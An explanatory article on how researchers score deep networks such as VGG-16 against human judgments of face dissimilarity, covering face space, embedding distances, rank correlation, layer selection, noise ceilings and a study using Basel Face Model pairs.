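# Do Deep Networks See the Same Differences Between Faces as People Do?

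## Measuring how different two faces look, to people and to networks

Perceived dissimilarity is how different two faces look to a person. Psychologists measure it by having people arrange, rate or compare faces. Researchers can also try to predict it with a deep neural network, a program that learns a task by adjusting millions of numerical weights. The network turns each face image into a long list of numbers, and the distance between two lists serves as the prediction. Researchers compare these predictions with people's judgments to learn what human face perception might be computing and what the numbers inside the network represent.

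A participant in an experiment sees two men of about the same age, one with a broader jaw. The bottom edge of the screen stands for identical faces and the top edge for faces as different as faces get. The participant drags the pair seven tenths of the way up, which gives a rating of 0.7. The distance between the network's two lists for the same images might be 41 units. These numbers can't be compared directly because they are on different scales, but the order of several pairs can be. If a second pair gets 0.3 from the participant and 25 from the network, the first pair is more different by both measures. Researchers compute a correlation score over dozens or hundreds of pairs to measure the network's alignment with human judgment.

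### Face space

In 1991, before these networks existed, the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed treating the difference between two faces as a distance in what he called face space. *Face-space* (Valentine, Lewis and Hills, 2014) describes the original proposal and what became of it. Each face is a point, and the more alike two faces look, the closer together they lie. The axes are whatever faces vary on, perhaps the height of the head, the distance between the eyes, age or masculinity; Valentine did not specify what the axes are or how many there are. Faces follow a normal distribution along every axis, and the average face lies at the origin, where the axes cross.

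Typical faces lie near the origin, and distinctive ones lie further out, where they have fewer neighbours. This explained why people remember distinctive faces better. Any error in encoding a face shifts its point a little, and in a crowded region a small shift is enough to move it to another person's point.

Valentine offered two versions, which differ in the role of the average face. In the norm-based version, the visual system encodes each face by its direction and distance from the average. Direction indicates whose face it is and distance indicates how distinctive it is, so a caricature has the same direction as the original face but lies further from the average. In the exemplar-based version, the brain needs no stored average, and only the distances between faces matter. In 2014 Valentine and his co-authors still considered the choice between the two versions open.

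In a face space with many axes, almost every face is far from the middle, because a face in the middle has to be average on every axis at once. Two-dimensional drawings of face space are misleading because they make most faces appear to be near the middle. With 398 independent axes, each with a standard deviation of 1, a randomly drawn face is about 19.95 standard deviations from the middle (the square root of 398), according to Jozwik, O’Keeffe and colleagues (2022), in *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*.

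The scheme also assumes that human ratings behave like distances, which may be false. The distance from A to C cannot be longer than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, but human ratings can violate this rule. Ryali, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Leveraging Computer Vision Face Representation to Understand Human Face Representation*, mention such violations as one possible reason why a single person's ratings can predict other people's rather poorly.

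### From an image to a list of numbers

Each network represents images in its own space. Many of the face experiments use VGG-16, a convolutional network that Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, designed to recognize objects in photographs. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image. Although the design is old, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, still use it because its local, step-by-step processing resembles the primate visual system more closely than newer transformer networks do.

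The input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers for each pixel, or 150,528 in total. A filter in the first layer is a 3 × 3 grid of weights for each colour channel. At every position in the image, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. One filter might give high values at vertical edges, another at a change from light to dark. The first layer has 64 filters, so its output is a stack of 64 maps, each as wide and high as the image. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, and the process repeats for a total of 13 convolutional layers. At five points the network shrinks the maps by keeping only the highest value in each 2 × 2 square. Over the 13 layers and five reductions, the width of the maps falls from 224 to 7 and their number grows from 64 to 512. Three fully connected layers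 follow, in which every unit uses all the values from the layer before. The first two have 4,096 outputs each, and the third, in the original network, has 1,000, one for each object category.

A value in the first layer depends on a 3 × 3 patch of pixels. With two such layers the patch is 5 × 5, and with three it is 7 × 7. The patch grows faster after each shrinking step, so a single value in a late layer can depend on most of a face.

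The values that a layer produces for an image are the image's embedding at that layer. In VGG-16, the embedding has about 3.2 million numbers at the first layer and 4,096 at the first fully connected layer. The distance between the embeddings of two images is their representational distance. Each of the 16 layers gives its own distance, so the layer must be specified. Two images can be far apart at one layer and close together at another. For example, if a woman is photographed twice, lit first from the left and then from the right, the two embeddings may be far apart at the first layer, because the bright and dark pixels have changed sides, but almost the same at a late layer of a network that has learned to identify people.

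It also depends on the formula. Suppose a layer had only two units, and three faces gave the embeddings A = (3, 4), B = (6, 8) and C = (4, 3). Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points:

A to B: √((6 − 3)² + (8 − 4)²) = √25 = 5

A to C: √((4 − 3)² + (3 − 4)²) = √2 ≈ 1.41

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, drawn as arrows from the origin. The cosine is the sum of the products of matching values, divided by the lengths of the two arrows:

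A to B: 1 − (3 × 6 + 4 × 8) / (5 × 10) = 1 − 1 = 0

A to C: 1 − (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 1 − 0.96 = 0.04

C is closer to A by Euclidean distance, but B is closer by cosine distance. The cosine distance between A and B is zero because B is A with every value doubled. In a norm-based face space, B would be a caricature of A. That interpretation is doubtful for a network, where the origin is the point at which every unit outputs zero and need not be the average face. Jozwik and colleagues note that poor-quality images cluster around the origin in face-trained networks.

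Guo and colleagues use squared Euclidean distance (25 and 2 in the example), which leaves the order of the pairs unchanged. Some researchers measure similarity with the dot product, the plain sum of products. Valentine and colleagues object that under this measure two faces become more alike when one moves further from the average. In the example, A scores 50 with B but only 25 with itself.

### What the network learned to do

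The VGG-16 architecture fixes the sequence of operations, while training sets the weights to suit a particular task, called the training objective. Four objectives recur in the face experiments.

- In face identification, the network learns to output the right identity label for each of many images of thousands of people.
- In object classification, it learns to sort photographs into categories of objects, usually the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection.
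- In autoencoding, it compresses an image into a short list of numbers from which a second network has to redraw the image. Nobody supplies labels.
- In inverse rendering, the training images come from a graphics program, and the network learns to recover the settings behind each one: the shape and texture of the face, its expression and pose, and the lighting.

These tasks may well produce different embeddings. Pose and lighting are nuisance variation, meaning they change the image but not the person's identity, so a network that identifies people does better by discarding them. An autoencoder has to keep them because it must reproduce details such as shadows, and an inverse-rendering network has to estimate them separately from the shape of the face. None of the four tasks uses human judgments of how different two faces look, so if the distances match those judgments, the match isn't a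 result of fitting to them.

### Artificial faces

Photographs of real people vary in many ways at once, and some of the people may be famous. Experimenters who want more control often generate faces with the Basel Face Model (BFM), a statistical model built from 3D scans of 200 adults. A principal component analysis of the scans finds the directions along which the faces vary most. Experimenters can then specify a new face with 199 numbers for its shape and 199 for its texture, meaning its surface colouring. Setting all of them to zero gives the average face. Experimenters can render any face from any angle under any light.

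The BFM is a face space with a known distance between any two faces. Jozwik and colleagues used it to make their images, and also compared how well it and the networks predicted people's judgments. They note that its sample of 200 people is small and skewed towards white and fairly young faces.

The network StyleGAN3 turns a random list of numbers into a photorealistic face, with hair, background and natural-looking light. The person does not exist, so no participant can recognize a celebrity. However, the experimenter cannot directly set the pose or lighting, and Guo and colleagues had to instruct participants to judge the faces and not the backgrounds. Other researchers reconstruct 3D heads from photographs. *Geometry matters* (2025) uses 194,261 judgments of faces made this way.

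### Collecting the judgments

In Jozwik and colleagues' arrangement task, participants dragged eight pairs of faces on a large touchscreen, placing each pair at a height that matched how different its two faces looked. Example pairs at the edges showed what "identical" and "maximum difference" meant. Height is a finer measure than a rating on a short scale, and participants could see the other seven pairs as they placed each one. Guo and colleagues ran the task online with six pairs per screen and labelled the top "most dissimilar face pair in this trial". The top of one screen may therefore stand for a larger difference than the top of the next, so heights from their version are safe to compare only within a screen.

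In rating tasks, people judge one pair at a time. Ryali and colleagues had people rate pairs of photographs from 1 (maximally dissimilar) to 9 (maximally similar), then subtracted each rating from 10 to turn similarity into dissimilarity. Because some people avoid the ends of such a scale and others use them often, the researchers also stretched each participant's answers to run from 0 to 1 before averaging. Covering all the pairs is harder. Their 595 photographs make 176,715 possible pairs, and 551 raters judged about 13 percent of them.

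A participant in an odd-one-out task sees three faces and picks the one that differs most, which implies that the other two are the most alike. This avoids the problem of participants misusing a rating scale, but the choice depends heavily on which three faces are shown together. A participant may pair a young man's face with an old man's when the third face is a woman's, but not when it is another young man's. Over many triples, the task captures how alike two faces are across changing contexts, as *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) explains for images of objects. The same paper derives a network's choice by computing the dot product for each of the three pairs and picking the image outside the highest-scoring pair. The task requires many trials, since a hundred faces make 4,950 pairs but 161,700 triples. *Dynamic presentation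 in 3D modulates face similarity judgments* reports 323,400 trials from 2,605 participants, for still and moving faces.

Asking which of two faces is closer to a target face suits a narrower question. In *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments*, Strehle and Tong (2025) showed people a target and two alternatives, one that differed from it in shape and the other in texture. Each choice compares the two kinds of difference but doesn't measure how large either looked. The network's choice is the alternative whose embedding correlates more strongly with the target's.

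People can also judge which of two pairs of faces is more dissimilar, as participants did in Carlin and Kriegeskorte's (2017) *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses*. The 12 faces made 66 pairs, so each participant needed 2,145 trials over four days to compare every pair with every other. Arranging pairs on a line gives similar information much faster, but people make each comparison somewhat less carefully.

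### Looking different and being a different person

How different two faces look is a separate question from whether they belong to the same person. A man may look different in photographs taken at 30 and at 55, and two sisters may look alike. Jozwik and colleagues collected both judgments on one screen. Participants arranged pairs of faces by how different the faces looked, then placed a line below which they took the two faces to show the same person. Visibly different faces often ended up below the line, perhaps because people allowed for ageing, weight change or a tan. Because a single line divided the pairs, participants could not mark one pair as the same person and a more similar pair as two people.

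The label at the bottom of the scale also matters here. It was "identical" in that experiment and "same person" in the one by Guo and colleagues, who told participants to put any pair showing one person at the bottom. Two views of one head from different angles therefore belong at the bottom of Guo and colleagues' scale but higher on the other, because the images are not identical.

Forensic examiners judge only whether two faces belong to the same person. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) used a scale from −5 (extremely strong support for different people) to 5 (extremely strong support for the same person). The scale measures the strength of the evidence, so a 0 means "inconclusive" and does not indicate a moderate difference in looks.

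This gap makes the comparison useful for interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent. To identify people, a network has to keep the images of each person closer to one another than to images of anyone else, but this leaves the positions of different people relative to each other largely unconstrained. The network could place lookalikes far apart and people with little visibly in common close together without losing accuracy. Towler and colleagues found networks that were as accurate as human experts but whose ratings of how similar faces were differed from the experts' ratings. We therefore can't infer from a recognition score alone that two faces with a small representational distance look alike to people.

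A good match with human judgments is better evidence, but it has more than one explanation. Guo and colleagues point out that faces that differ in 3D shape, gender or expression also tend to differ in colour and surface detail, so a network that represented only colour and surface detail could still predict people's judgments fairly well. Distances also don't determine what each unit represents. Rotating all of a layer's embeddings about the origin in the same way preserves every Euclidean distance but gives each unit a different mixture of features.

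## How the match is scored: rank correlation, best layer and noise ceiling

Researchers score a network's match with people by representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method that neuroscientists use to compare brain activity with models. Because RSA compares distances with distances rather than matching individual units, it works even though a layer can have millions of values and a participant supplies only a few heights on a screen. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) published software for the method and advice on its statistics in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) revised much of that advice in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*.

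In the usual form of RSA, researchers take n images, fill one table with the model's distances for all n(n − 1)/2 pairs and another with the measured ones, and correlate the two tables. The face experiments often use selected pairs instead. Each set of faces in Guo and colleagues' experiments has 144 images, which would make 10,296 pairs, but participants judge only 72 of them, six to a screen, and no image belongs to two pairs. For one participant and one layer, the steps are:

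1. Feed both images of each pair to the network and record their embeddings at that layer.
2. Compute the distance between the two embeddings, which gives six distances for a screen.
3. Take the heights at which the participant placed the same six pairs. Participants arrange every screen twice, and the researchers average the two heights.
4. Correlate the six distances with the six heights.
5. Do the same for the other 11 screens and average the 12 correlations.

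The correlation stays within a screen because heights on different screens may not be comparable.

### Spearman's correlation, worked by hand

For step 4, Guo and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It replaces the heights and the distances with their ranks, where 1 is the most similar pair and 6 the most different. Suppose the ranks for one screen are these:

| Face pair | A | B | C | D | E | F |
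|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Network's rank | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Difference (d) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| d² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, and n is 6, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (6 × 35) = 0.886

The network has swapped B with C and E with F. It would score 0.943 with only one of those swaps and 1 with neither. No score between those two values is possible, because ρ changes in steps of 0.057 when there are six untied pairs. Swapping only the most similar pair with the most different one would lower the score to −0.43.

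### What ranks discard

A participant might place B at 0.50 and C at 0.51, or B at 0.10 and C at 0.90 with nothing in between. If the network swaps them, its rank correlation falls by 0.057 in both cases, although only the first mistake is trivial.

Transforming the network's distances also leaves ρ unchanged, as long as their order is preserved. *Geometric Stability* (2026) proves that a strictly increasing function preserves the order of the distances, including ties, so their ranks and anything computed from those ranks stay the same. Squaring is such a function because distances are never negative. For a given layer and set of pairs, Guo and colleagues' squared distances would therefore give the same ρ as the unsquared distances that Jozwik and colleagues use.

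Pearson's correlation, written r, works on the values themselves:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are the heights and the distances, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Spearman's ρ is the same formula applied to ranks. Adding a constant to all the distances, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves r unchanged, but a nonlinear change to the distances generally changes r. If the heights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and the distances are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, then r is 1. Squaring the distances lowers r to 0.979, while ρ stays at 1.

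The choice of measure depends on how a researcher expects distance to relate to dissimilarity. Pearson's correlation assumes that equal differences in distance correspond to equal differences in dissimilarity. Cosine similarity, which Schütt and colleagues also discuss, further assumes that zero distance corresponds to zero dissimilarity. Rank correlation assumes only that dissimilarity increases with distance. Nili and colleagues recommend ranks because researchers seldom have grounds for expecting a linear relation, and Guo and colleagues chose them partly to avoid fitting extra parameters.

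Jozwik and colleagues used Pearson's correlation. The fixed example pairs on their screens put the heights on something closer to a common scale. They also scored each model after fitting an S-shaped curve from its distances to the judgments, which is another way to handle a nonlinear scale. Using ranks instead discards some information. If a network correctly predicts that one pair looks far more different than the other five, ρ does not reflect the size of the gap.

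Scores from the two papers are therefore hard to compare, because a correlation of 0.5 over 232 pairs ranging from identical faces to opposite extremes doesn't mean the same as an average correlation of 0.5 over screens of six.

### Ties

Participants can tie two pairs by placing them side by side at the same height. Tied pairs are usually each given the average of the ranks they occupy, so two pairs tied for third and fourth place each get 3.5. This works tolerably well when only the human judgments contain ties, but it can be misleading when a model predicts ties.

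For example, a crude model might only sort the six pairs into "similar" and "different", giving them the ranks 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5. If a participant's ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, Pearson's formula gives a correlation of 0.878 between the two sets. A more detailed model ranks the pairs 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, 6. It makes the same division and orders the three most different pairs correctly, but it gets the order of the three most similar pairs wrong and scores 0.829. The crude model scores higher because it doesn't predict an order within each group.

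Nili and colleagues found the same problem in simulated data. Under Spearman's correlation, two models that sorted images into categories scored significantly higher than the model that had generated the data. They recommended Kendall's τ_a whenever some models predict ties. τ_a is the number of pairs of entries that both lists rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Under τ_a the true model scored highest, but τ_a is slow to compute for large tables.

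Schütt and colleagues prefer a faster solution, which the earlier version of their paper, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021), derives in an appendix. It breaks the ties at random and takes the average ρ over all the ways of breaking them. Nobody has to draw the random orders, because the average has a simple formula. For six pairs it is

ρ_a = Σ(p − 3.5)(q − 3.5) / 17.5

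where p and q are the two sets of ranks, with ties averaged. The crude model now scores 0.771 and falls behind the detailed one, which keeps its 0.829. Guo and colleagues use this version. Distances computed from thousands of activation values are rarely exactly equal, so any ties in their data should come mostly from the participants. Such a tie lowers the best available score. If a participant places the third and fourth pairs at the same height, a network that predicts no ties can reach at most 0.971.

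### How noisy one screen is

A ρ based on only six pairs is weak evidence of a match. If a network's order had nothing to do with the participant's, all 720 possible orders would be equally likely, and ρ would average 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) = 1/√5, or about 0.45. Twelve of the 720 orders score 0.886 or more, so a result as high as the one in the table above would occur by chance in one of every 60 screens on average.

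Averaging over a participant's 12 screens shrinks the standard deviation to 0.45/√12, about 0.13. Averaging over 12 participants would shrink it to about 0.04 if their results were independent, but they aren't, because all 12 judge the same pairs. If the network's order happens to match one person's judgments on a screen, it will also tend to match those of others who judge that screen similarly. Adding participants can't remove these chance matches, but adding face pairs can, which is one reason to use many sets of faces. Guo and colleagues used 12 sets for each kind of face and each way of choosing the pairs.

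### The Fisher z transformation

Correlations can't exceed 1, so high ones bunch together, and their noise shrinks as they approach the limit. Many statistical tests assume noise of about the same size everywhere. Researchers therefore often stretch the scale with the Fisher z transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

Near zero, z and ρ are almost equal. Near 1, z grows without limit, and at exactly 1 it is infinite. With hundreds of pairs, a perfect correlation practically never occurs. With six it can easily occur, so Guo and colleagues first replace any ρ above 1 − 10⁻⁶ with that value (and do the same at the negative end). The top of the scale then looks like this:

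| Network's order on one screen | ρ | z |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 1.000 | 7.25 |
| One swap of neighbours | 0.943 | 1.76 |
| Two separate swaps of neighbours | 0.886 | 1.40 |

Going from two swaps to one raises z by 0.36, and going from one to none raises it by 5.49. The second figure depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 1 − 10⁻³, a perfect screen would have scored 3.80. A single tie in the participant's placements also reduces the highest possible score, because it limits ρ to 0.971, which corresponds to a z of 2.12.

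Averages of z can therefore rank two networks differently from averages of ρ. Suppose one network scores 0.6 on all 12 screens. Another scores 1 on one screen and 0.486 on the other 11. The first has the higher average ρ, 0.60 against 0.53, but the second has the higher average z, 1.09 against 0.69.

For the same reason, a difference in z has no fixed equivalent in ρ. If two networks both have a ρ near 0.5 on every screen, a difference of 0.1 in average z corresponds to about 0.075 in ρ. But the same 0.1 could arise if one network ordered an extra 2 percent of screens perfectly where the other made a single swap, and average ρ would then differ by only about 0.001. Guo and colleagues run their significance tests on z but plot the average ρ of each network, so a reader needs the plots to judge how large a significant difference is.

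### Choosing the best layer

The scoring described so far applies to one layer, and VGG-16 has 16. Nobody knows in advance which of them should resemble human perception, so researchers commonly represent the network by the layer that best matches the human judgments. Jozwik and colleagues did this for their networks.

If the same judgments are used to choose the best layer and to score it, the score will be too high on average. If 16 layers are equally good and their measured scores differ only through independent noise, the highest score will be on average 1.77 standard errors above the true value. For a single participant's 12 screens, the standard error under chance is 0.13, so even if a network had no relation to human judgment, its best layer would score about 0.23.

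The real bias is usually smaller because neighbouring layers give similar distances, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation were 0.9 between every two layers, the bias would be 0.56 standard errors instead of 1.77. The bias is also smaller when one layer is clearly better than the rest, because noise then rarely changes which layer is chosen. It also shrinks in absolute terms as the data grow.

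The boost from choosing the best layer does not cancel out when researchers compare models. Under the same assumptions, the best of eight layers scores 1.42 standard errors too high, so an eight-layer network such as AlexNet has a slight disadvantage against a 16-layer one. A model with a single set of distances, such as the raw pixel differences between two images, gets no boost. Even among networks with 16 layers each, the boost is larger for those whose layers differ more from one another.

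### Leave-one-subject-out cross-validation

Guo and colleagues keep the choice of layer separate from the scoring by splitting up the participants. Twelve people judge each set of faces. For each network, the procedure is:

1. Set one participant aside.
2. For every layer, compute the average ρ over all screens of the other 11 participants.
3. Select the layer with the highest average.
4. Score that layer on the participant set aside in step 1.
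5. Repeat until every participant has been the one set aside, then average the 12 scores.

A participant's own noise can no longer raise the score by influencing the choice of layer. A small example with three participants and two layers shows the difference:

| Participant set aside | ρ for layer A | ρ for layer B | Layer the other two select | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | B (0.45 against 0.33) | 0.30 |
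| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | A (0.48 against 0.35) | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.40 | A (0.45 against 0.40) | 0.36 |

Choosing the best layer using all participants' scores would select A and give its average, 0.42. Cross-validation gives 0.32, which is lower than the average of either layer (B's is 0.40), so it can underestimate the match when there are very few people and two nearly equal layers. Participant 1's high score on layer A influences which layer is chosen for the other two participants, but not for participant 1. With 12 participants, each one has less influence on the choice.

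The selected layer can differ between participants, so the final score evaluates the procedure for choosing a layer rather than any particular layer. Schütt and colleagues use the term "selection model" for any model that offers several sets of distances, one of which is chosen using part of the data.

The procedure guards against overfitting to particular people but not to particular faces. All the participants judged the same 72 pairs, both the 11 whose judgments are used to select the layer and the one whose judgments are used to score it. If layer 9 happens to suit those pairs, it will do well in both steps but may do worse on new faces.

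Schütt and colleagues address this by splitting the images as well as the people. For Guo and colleagues' data, a researcher could select the layer on 11 participants and six screens, then score it on the twelfth participant and the other six screens. This is easy when the images are compared in separate pairs. With a full table of distances, splitting the images discards every distance between an image in one part and an image in the other. A researcher could also select the layer on 11 of the 12 sets of faces and score it on the remaining set.

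Jozwik and colleagues split their data both ways when they fitted their S-shaped curves. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, a study of hearing, similarly reports splitting 165 sounds in ten different ways and calculating the noise ceiling only from the 82 test sounds in each split.

### Generalizing to new people and new faces

The same distinction matters for significance tests. A test across participants checks whether one network would still beat another if different people judged the same pairs. Researchers usually want to know whether the result would hold for different faces too.

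Schütt and colleagues measured how often tests that allow only for variation between people wrongly identify a difference between models. They simulated two models that were equally accurate over 1,000 images, then gave the simulated participants only a small sample of those images. By chance, one model fits any such sample slightly better. The tests counted this as a real difference more often as the number of people grew. With 40 simulated people, the false-positive rate reached 60 percent, compared with 5 percent for a valid test.

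A test that allows for the choice of images needs an estimate of how much the scores would change with new ones. Schütt and colleagues get it by bootstrapping, which means drawing images at random from the experiment's own set, with repeats, and recomputing the scores many times. Doing this for people and images together overstates the uncertainty, because the measurement noise enters the result three times. Resampling only the people, or only the images, includes the noise once each. The three variances can therefore be combined so that the surplus cancels:

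corrected variance ≈ 2 × (variance from people + variance from images) − variance from both

In their simulations this estimate was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 images.

Guo and colleagues instead used a linear mixed-effects model of the z scores. It has a separate baseline for each participant and each screen, so it accounts for screens on which all networks do badly, but not for screens that happen to suit one network better than another. The researchers tried versions in which the differences between networks could vary, but the fits failed or gave unstable estimates. Their margins of error may therefore be somewhat too narrow for claims about new faces. But each comparison within one kind of face and one way of choosing pairs uses 864 different pairs, so chance affects it less than it would with a single set of 72.

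A score significantly above zero is weak evidence that a network sees faces as people do, whichever test is used. Two nearly identical photographs look alike to people and are close together in almost any representation, so even very different models tend to correlate positively with human judgments. Nili and colleagues and Schütt and colleagues recommend comparing models with one another and with the best score the data allow.

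### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model would score below 1, because it makes one prediction for each screen, and no single order of six pairs can perfectly match 12 participants who disagree. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the score a perfect model would get.

The first step is to find the one order that agrees best with everybody. Guo and colleagues give the formula

r* = ranks((1/n) Σ rᵢ)

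where rᵢ is the list of ranks from participant i and n is now the number of participants. In words: average the ranks that each pair received, then rank the averages. This works because, apart from constants, the average ρ is the sum of each pair's predicted rank times its average human rank. That sum is largest when the highest predicted rank goes to the pair with the highest average, the next highest to the next, and so on.

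Suppose three participants rank six pairs as follows:

| Face pair | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Participant 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Participant 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Average rank | 1.00 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 4.00 | 4.67 | 5.67 |
| r* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The order r* scores 1 with the first participant and 0.829 with each of the other two, an average of 0.886. This average is the upper bound of the noise ceiling, the highest score any fixed order can get on these three people. A perfect model would probably score lower, because r* partly reflects chance variation in their judgments.

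Researchers calculate the lower bound by predicting each participant's ranking from only the other participants' rankings. The average ranks of participants 2 and 3 give the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, which matches participant 1 exactly, for a correlation of 1. The average ranks of participants 1 and 3 give 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 6, which has a correlation of 0.657 with participant 2. Participants 1 and 2 predict participant 3 equally well. The average of the three correlations is 0.771. This estimate tends to be too low because an average of only two people is noisy. The expected score of a perfect model lies between the two bounds, which move closer together as more people take part.

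Nili and colleagues recommend looking for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling. If the best model reaches a ceiling far below 1, they recommend improving the experiment first, because the data are too noisy to reveal the model's remaining faults. A model that reaches the ceiling in a noisy experiment may therefore fall short of it in a better one. When Jozwik and colleagues repeated their experiment with fewer people and one session instead of two, most of their models reached the ceiling, which they attributed to the noisier data.

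The ceiling also depends on who is in the sample. Guo and colleagues excluded participants whose two arrangements of the same screens didn't reliably agree, which should raise the ceiling. Every disagreement between people also counts as noise. If one participant consistently gives more weight to skin colour and another to jaw shape, a model of either person could in principle exceed the ceiling in predicting that person's judgments, but a model that makes the same prediction for everyone could not.

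Guo and colleagues treat the lower bound as another model in their significance tests, one that predicts each participant from the other 11. The gaps they report between the networks and the ceiling are therefore also in z units and depend strongly on the number of perfectly ordered screens.

### One layer for a whole network

Scoring each network by its best layer makes networks easier to compare, but the score doesn't show which layer produced the match. Two networks can have the same score even if one peaks at layer 3 and the other at layer 14. A peak at layer 3 is weak evidence about the training objective, because early layers that respond to edges and colours tend to give similar distances whatever the network was trained to do. The claim that human face perception works like a face-identification network is more convincing if identification training has changed the best layer a good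 deal.

The best layer may also change with the faces. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, it was early, middle or late depending on the kind of face and the network. They conclude that no single layer of these networks corresponds to the space in which people judge similarity, and suggest that people may draw on both low-level and high-level properties. A best-layer score can't represent that mixture. Combining layers could, but it requires fitted weights, which can overfit.

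A face recognition system typically compares people by its final embedding, so the best-matching layer may not show whether the system confuses the faces that people find similar. Answering that question requires a separate score for the final layer, even if a middle layer matches human judgments more closely.

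## 232 pairs of computer-generated faces and 16 models

Jozwik and colleagues had people judge 232 pairs of Basel faces and scored 16 models on how well they matched the judgments. Earlier studies had considered only four of the 16. Six were neural networks, and the rest ranged from raw pixel values to the coordinates that generated the faces. Several very different models scored almost equally well, partly because of how the researchers had chosen the pairs.

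### Eight lengths and eight angles

Any two faces in the BFM form a triangle with the average face, defined by the two faces' distances from the average, r₁ and r₂, and the angle θ between their directions. The researchers used eight evenly spaced distances from 0 to 40 standard deviations and eight evenly spaced angles from 0 to 180 degrees.

Seven of the lengths are greater than zero. They make (7 × 7 + 7) / 2 = 28 combinations, including pairs of equal lengths and ignoring order. Each combination occurs at all eight angles, which gives 28 × 8 = 224 pairs. The average face has no direction, so the angle doesn't matter when one length is zero. The other length can then take any of the eight values, which adds 8 pairs, for a total of 232.

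The distance between the two faces is the third side of the triangle:

d = √(r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂ cos θ)

Two faces that lie 40 units from the average in opposite directions are 80 units apart, the largest distance in the experiment. Faces with lengths of 17.1 and 22.9 and an angle of 77 degrees are about 25 units apart. When the lengths are equal and the angle is zero, the two faces are identical. This is the case for 8 of the 232 pairs, including the average face paired with itself, and any model that computes a distance from the images correctly gives those 8 pairs a distance of zero.

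For each triangle, the researchers drew two random faces that fitted it. They did this twice, so set A and set B have the same 232 triangles but different faces.

Randomly drawn pairs would have covered a much narrower range of distances. A random face lies about 20 units from the average face, and in a space with 398 axes the directions of two such faces are almost perpendicular. The distance between them is therefore close to √(20² + 20²), or 28 units, and nearly always between 26 and 30. Spreading the distances from 0 to 80 makes the pairs easier to tell apart, although some of the faces furthest from the average look slightly caricatured. The wide range also raises the score of any model that can distinguish a small difference from a huge one. A high score therefore doesn't show how well a model would order pairs of ordinary strangers, most of whom are about equally far apart in the BFM.

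### The judgments and how repeatable they were

Participants arranged the pairs on a 43-inch touchscreen lying flat on a desk, with each face about 7 centimetres high. Each session covered all 232 pairs in 29 screens of eight. The "maximum difference" example on every screen was a pair 80 units apart. Participants finished each screen by placing the "same identity" line, which separated pairs that seemed to show one person from those that seemed to show two.

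Twenty-six people judged set A in two sessions, and 15 of them returned six months later to judge set B. On set A, the average correlation was 0.80 between two people and 0.85 between one person's two sessions. On set B, the correlation between people was 0.79.

For the 15 people who did all three sessions, the two sessions with the same faces correlated at 0.85. When the researchers matched the pairs in set A with the pairs in set B that had the same triangle, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.77. If a pair's height is the sum of the effects of the triangle and the particular faces, plus random noise, then the triangle accounts for about 76 percent of the variance, the particular faces for 9 percent and noise for 15 percent. The 9 percent may be too high, because people's judgments could have drifted over the six months. Jozwik and colleagues cite this as their reason for giving little weight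 to the drop in correlation.

This leaves little room for some networks to predict the judgments much better than others. A model that responded only to the triangle, with no information about whose faces were in it, could predict most of what is predictable in the judgments.

The same comparison tests whether the BFM is perceptually isotropic, meaning that rotating both faces in a pair about the average doesn't change how different they look. The researchers conclude that it approximately is. To check whether a pair's position matters when its distance stays the same, they also grouped pairs with similar distances and tested whether a wider angle made the faces look more different. They found only weak evidence that it did.

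That result is relevant to Valentine's two versions of face space. If people encode faces relative to the average, two faces on opposite sides of it might look more different than two equally distant faces on the same side. An earlier study reported this effect, but in the 232 pairs, plain Euclidean distance explained the judgments best. Jozwik and colleagues suggest that the effects of the average face may be subtler than people thought. They don't claim to refute the earlier work, which varied faces along only one or a few dimensions.

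### An S-shaped relation

A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, fitted the relationship between BFM distance and perceived dissimilarity better than a straight line did (goodness of fit 0.86, compared with 0.82). The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so an extra 10 units of BFM distance makes the most difference to people when two faces are already moderately far apart, and little when they are nearly identical or extremely different.

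The researchers suggest that the curve may flatten at the upper end because the most distant faces look like caricatures. The task could also have contributed, because participants could not place a pair above the top of the screen. The average height of the "same identity" line was not far below the level at which the curve flattens, so people may treat faces that clearly belong to different people as completely different and make finer distinctions only between faces that could belong to one person.

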